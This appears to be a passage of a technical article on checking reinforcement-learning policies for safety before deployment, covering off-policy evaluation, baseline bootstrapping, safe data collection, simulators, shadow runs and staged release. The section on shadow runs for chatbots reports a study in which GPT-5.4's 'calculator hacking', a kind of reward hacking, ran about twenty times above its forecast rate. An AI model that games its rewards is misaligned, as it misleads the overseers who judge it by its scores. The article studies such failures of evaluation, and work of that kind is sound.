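Steier's worked example uses a grid with 5,000 recorded episodes of random movement. The effective sample size was 74, too low for the policy to pass the gate. Adding 200 episodes raised it to 312, and the policy passed. But those 200 episodes came from the candidate policy itself, with some random actions added. On a road, collecting them would mean running a policy that had not yet passed the gate.

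Effective sample size can also fail as a diagnostic when the evaluator has to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities. Li tested how well it separates accurate estimates from inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.84 with a flexible model of the probabilities and 0.54 with logistic regression. When the model gave everyone the same probability of treatment, it scored 0.05, so the ranking was almost exactly reversed. The typical error was 0.037 in the quarter of cases with the lowest effective sample size and 0.349 in the quarter with the highest.

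This happens because a constant probability gives every matching record the same weight. The effective sample size is then just the number of records that match the target policy. That number is highest where the true probabilities are most extreme, which is where wrong weights cause the most error.

*When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?* (2023) presents a method that predicts whether estimates will be reliable for a given policy and dataset. The method also identifies the cases that make evaluation hard, which could show where to collect more data.

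Declining to judge the new policy adds no new danger, but it leaves the old policy in place. If the old policy has a cost of 40 and the limit is 25, it will keep violating the safety constraint in the meantime.

### Staying close to the old policy

When the log supports only part of a new policy, a developer can keep that part and fall back on the old policy elsewhere. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, do this as follows:

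1. Count how often each action appears in each state.
2. If an action's count is below a chosen threshold, copy the old policy's probability for it.
3. Give the rest of the probability in that state to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
4. Re-estimate the values under the new policy, and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

For example, in one state a robot's old policy turns left with probability 0.50, goes straight with 0.45 and reverses with 0.05. The log contains 50, 45 and 5 cases of these actions, and the threshold is 20. Reversing falls below the threshold, so it keeps its probability of 0.05. If going straight has a higher estimated value than turning left, its probability rises to 0.95. An action that the old policy never took keeps a probability of zero, so a warehouse robot that never reversed near the loading bay would not start doing so.

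Under the basic method, the new policy also keeps taking a rare dangerous action at the old rate. A variant lets the new policy take poorly recorded actions less often than before, but not more often. This variant has no proven guarantee, although it did better in most of the experiments.

For the basic method, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the old policy's:

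ζ = (4V_max / (1−γ)) × √( (2/N) × log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − estimated improvement

N is the threshold, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible return. One of the paper's test problems has 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns of at most 1. With N = 20 and 95% confidence, the first term is about 128, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of each action in each state.

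The evidence for small thresholds therefore comes from experiments. On this problem, the old policy had a value of 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 logs and looked at the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary offline learning improved the average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from large logs, because some actions appeared only once or twice. The variant outperformed the old policy even in the worst 1%. In a helicopter simulation, ordinary deep Q-learning made the policy worse on average. A neural network version of the new method, with a threshold of at least 8, beat the old policy even in the worst tenth of runs.

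The method's caution can make it miss improvements. On random problems with a poor old policy and a small log, ordinary learning found better policies. The guarantee also covers reward relative to the old policy, not whether cost stays under a limit. A developer could apply it to cost by treating cost as negative reward. If the old policy has a cost of 15 and the limit is 25, the allowed shortfall ζ could then be as large as 10. If the old policy already exceeds the limit, a guarantee of matching it isn't enough.

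Staying close in this sense doesn't make importance sampling reliable either. Raising an action's probability from 0.45 to 0.95 gives an importance ratio of 2.1, and the product of these ratios over 20 such decisions is about 3 million.

### Collecting a little new data

An evaluator can also run a temporary policy chosen to collect the missing evidence. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) proposed this for comparing a target policy with a baseline under a safety constraint. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for sequences of decisions, called SCOPE:

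1. Use the existing log to estimate the future reward and cost of each action under the target policy.
2. Working back from the last decision, choose the action probabilities that minimise the variance of the reweighted reward. In every state, keep the expected future cost within 1 + ε times the target policy's.
3. Run the resulting policy, and estimate the target policy's reward with per-decision importance sampling.

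With ε = 0, the temporary policy should incur no more cost per episode than the target policy. In a simulated grid, running the target policy incurred a total cost of 1,000. SCOPE reached the same accuracy at a cost of 425, while an older method that ignored cost needed 880. On five simulated control tasks, SCOPE reduced the cost by 25.4% to 57.5%.

However, the constraint is relative to the target policy's cost. If the target policy has a true cost of 60 per episode when the limit is 25, the temporary policy may also have a cost of 60. Chen and colleagues say that a fixed limit could replace the relative one, but that no policy might then satisfy it. They also acknowledge that a very small log can make the temporary policy inaccurate. In that case they recommend running the target policy itself, which a check before deployment is meant to avoid.

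The savings also apply to estimating reward, but they can disappear when the aim is to estimate cost. In the one-decision vehicle example, most accidents happen at high speed, so the most efficient policy for measuring the accident rate would drive fast 91% of the time, compared with 80% for the target policy. It would have accidents on 27.7% of trips instead of 25%. With ε = 0, the constraint rules out that policy, and the best permitted policy is the target policy.

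A simpler approach is to mix a few new actions into the old policy. In their recommender experiment, Kiyohara and colleagues tested a method that followed the old policy 95% of the time and otherwise chose a new item at random. It kept about 98% to 99% of the old policy's reward, and none of its 90 runs fell below the 95% threshold. But that test had only one decision per user. With 20 decisions per episode, 64% of episodes would contain at least one random action, and a single random action might cause an accident.

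An operator can also build up a margin of reward before trying a new policy. The algorithm in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) pessimistically estimates the total reward through the next episode. It runs the new policy only if this total stays above a fixed share of what the old policy would have received, and otherwise runs the old policy.

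The same idea works for cost. Suppose the old policy has an average cost of 15, the limit is 25, and no episode can have a cost above 1,000. After 98 episodes of the old policy, the operator can run one episode of the new policy, and the expected average over all 99 will stay below 25 even in the worst case. That one episode could still have a cost of 1,000, however. The pessimistic estimate can allow new policies sooner if they are similar enough to earlier ones for importance weights to work.

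### Asking experts about actions not taken

Experts can judge what would probably have happened after a different action. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) studies how to spend a limited budget on such judgements for one-step decisions. The method uses the judgements in the predictive model of a doubly robust estimate, but only real outcomes in the weighted correction. If the behaviour probabilities are known and the log covers every relevant action, biased judgements change the estimate's variance but don't bias it.

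Adding more expert judgements can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose the behaviour policy takes an action 10% of the time, the log has 20 cases of it, and the action's true accident rate is 20%. An expert overstates that rate by 10 percentage points, and the expert's answers vary as much as real outcomes do. The formula of Xiang and colleagues, applied to this action alone, gives the lowest variance with about 11 judgements. With more than 51, the estimate would be less accurate than with none.

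Their allocation method reduced the mean squared error by 20.58% in a simulated clinical problem with several sources of judgements, and by 10.77% in an education problem where language models supplied the judgements. The root mean squared error therefore fell by about 11% and 5.5%. In the clinical problem, an estimate's standard deviation of 5 would fall to about 4.5, which would rarely change whether the policy is judged to meet a cost limit.

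Experts could contribute more where the log has no data, but there the method no longer protects against bias, because no real outcomes can correct an expert's guess. This would happen if, for example, the log contained no case of reversing near the loading bay. The evaluator could still ask the expert for a maximum plausible cost, which the earlier worst-case bound for missing actions requires.

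### Simulators and shadow runs

A simulator lets the evaluator run the whole policy without endangering anyone, and engineers can add hazards that the log lacks. Robotics papers from 2026 have compared the success rates predicted by learned simulators with those of real robots. *ProWorld* (2026) did so for 12 combinations of policy and task and found a correlation of 0.95. The line that best fits its results, in percentages, is:

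predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.53

The simulator would predict a success rate of about 19% for a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time, and a failure rate of about 7.5% for a policy that never fails. A simulator with errors of this size can rank policies well, but it couldn't show that a failure rate is below 1%.

The simulator in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) did even better on ranking, with a correlation of 0.983 for six policies over 90 sessions each. But it received each policy's sequence of actions for the session, so the policy didn't have to react to simulated images. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both simulators made tasks look easier than they were, although the comparison used only five real runs per policy and task. All three papers measured success or progress at a task, not damage or injury.

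In a shadow run, the new policy receives live inputs and proposes actions while the old policy stays in control. Engineers can see how often the new policy proposes something forbidden, but not what would have happened if its actions had been carried out. The old policy also determines which situations come up during the test. In the two-decision vehicle example, a shadow run would meet crowded traffic on 30% of trips, while the new policy would meet it on 45% if it were in control.

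Shadow runs are more informative for chatbots, because much of the misbehaviour is visible in the reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a related method at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. A grading model counted several kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers repeated the count on real conversations after release.

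When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour in the newest model, GPT-5.4, the forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, but they were not more accurate on average.

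The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (scoring well in training by unintended means). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. If the limit had been 10, the model would have passed with 3.5 times the permitted rate. It would have passed even if the evaluator had allowed for a fivefold error by requiring a forecast below 2.

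Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. Using conversations from the older model mattered less. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

### Staged release

If the question is still open, an operator can release the policy in stages and stop at the first accident. It takes 299 accident-free episodes to show with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. These figures hold only if the episodes are independent and resemble those that will follow.

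Collecting these episodes puts people at risk. If the true accident rate is exactly 1%, an operator who runs all 299 episodes, even after an accident, would expect about three accidents. Stopping at the first accident limits the total to one, but there is still a 95% chance that one will occur. The same figures apply to 2,995 episodes at a true rate of 0.1%.

| True accident rate | Chance of 299 accident-free episodes | Chance of 2,995 accident-free episodes |
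|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 74% |

A policy ten times safer than the limit therefore still fails the test about a quarter of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to be nearly 60 times safer than the limit.

The operator could allow one accident, which raises the required number of episodes to 473 for an accident rate of 1% and about 4,740 for 0.1%. But the operator has to decide this before the trial. An operator who plans for 299 clean episodes, has one accident and then extends the trial to 473 episodes would approve a policy with a true accident rate of 1% about 7.5% of the time, instead of 5%.

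Stopping at the first accident also works only if the episodes don't all run at once. If 100 vehicles start together and the true accident rate is 5%, they will have five accidents on average before the operator can react. A valid off-policy upper bound of 5% can't show that a policy meets a 1% limit, but it still shows that a first batch of ten vehicles will have at most 0.5 accidents on average.

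Results from a small release may not apply to a full one. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that when a new recommender serves only a few users, the rest of the system remains adapted to the old one. This often makes the new recommender look worse than it would after full release. For vehicles, a small release could instead make a new policy look safer than it would be after full release. An aggressive driving policy may cause few accidents while most surrounding vehicles drive cautiously and make room, but could cause many more once most of them use the same policy. The operator therefore has to keep the stopping rule in force as the share of vehicles using the new policy grows.
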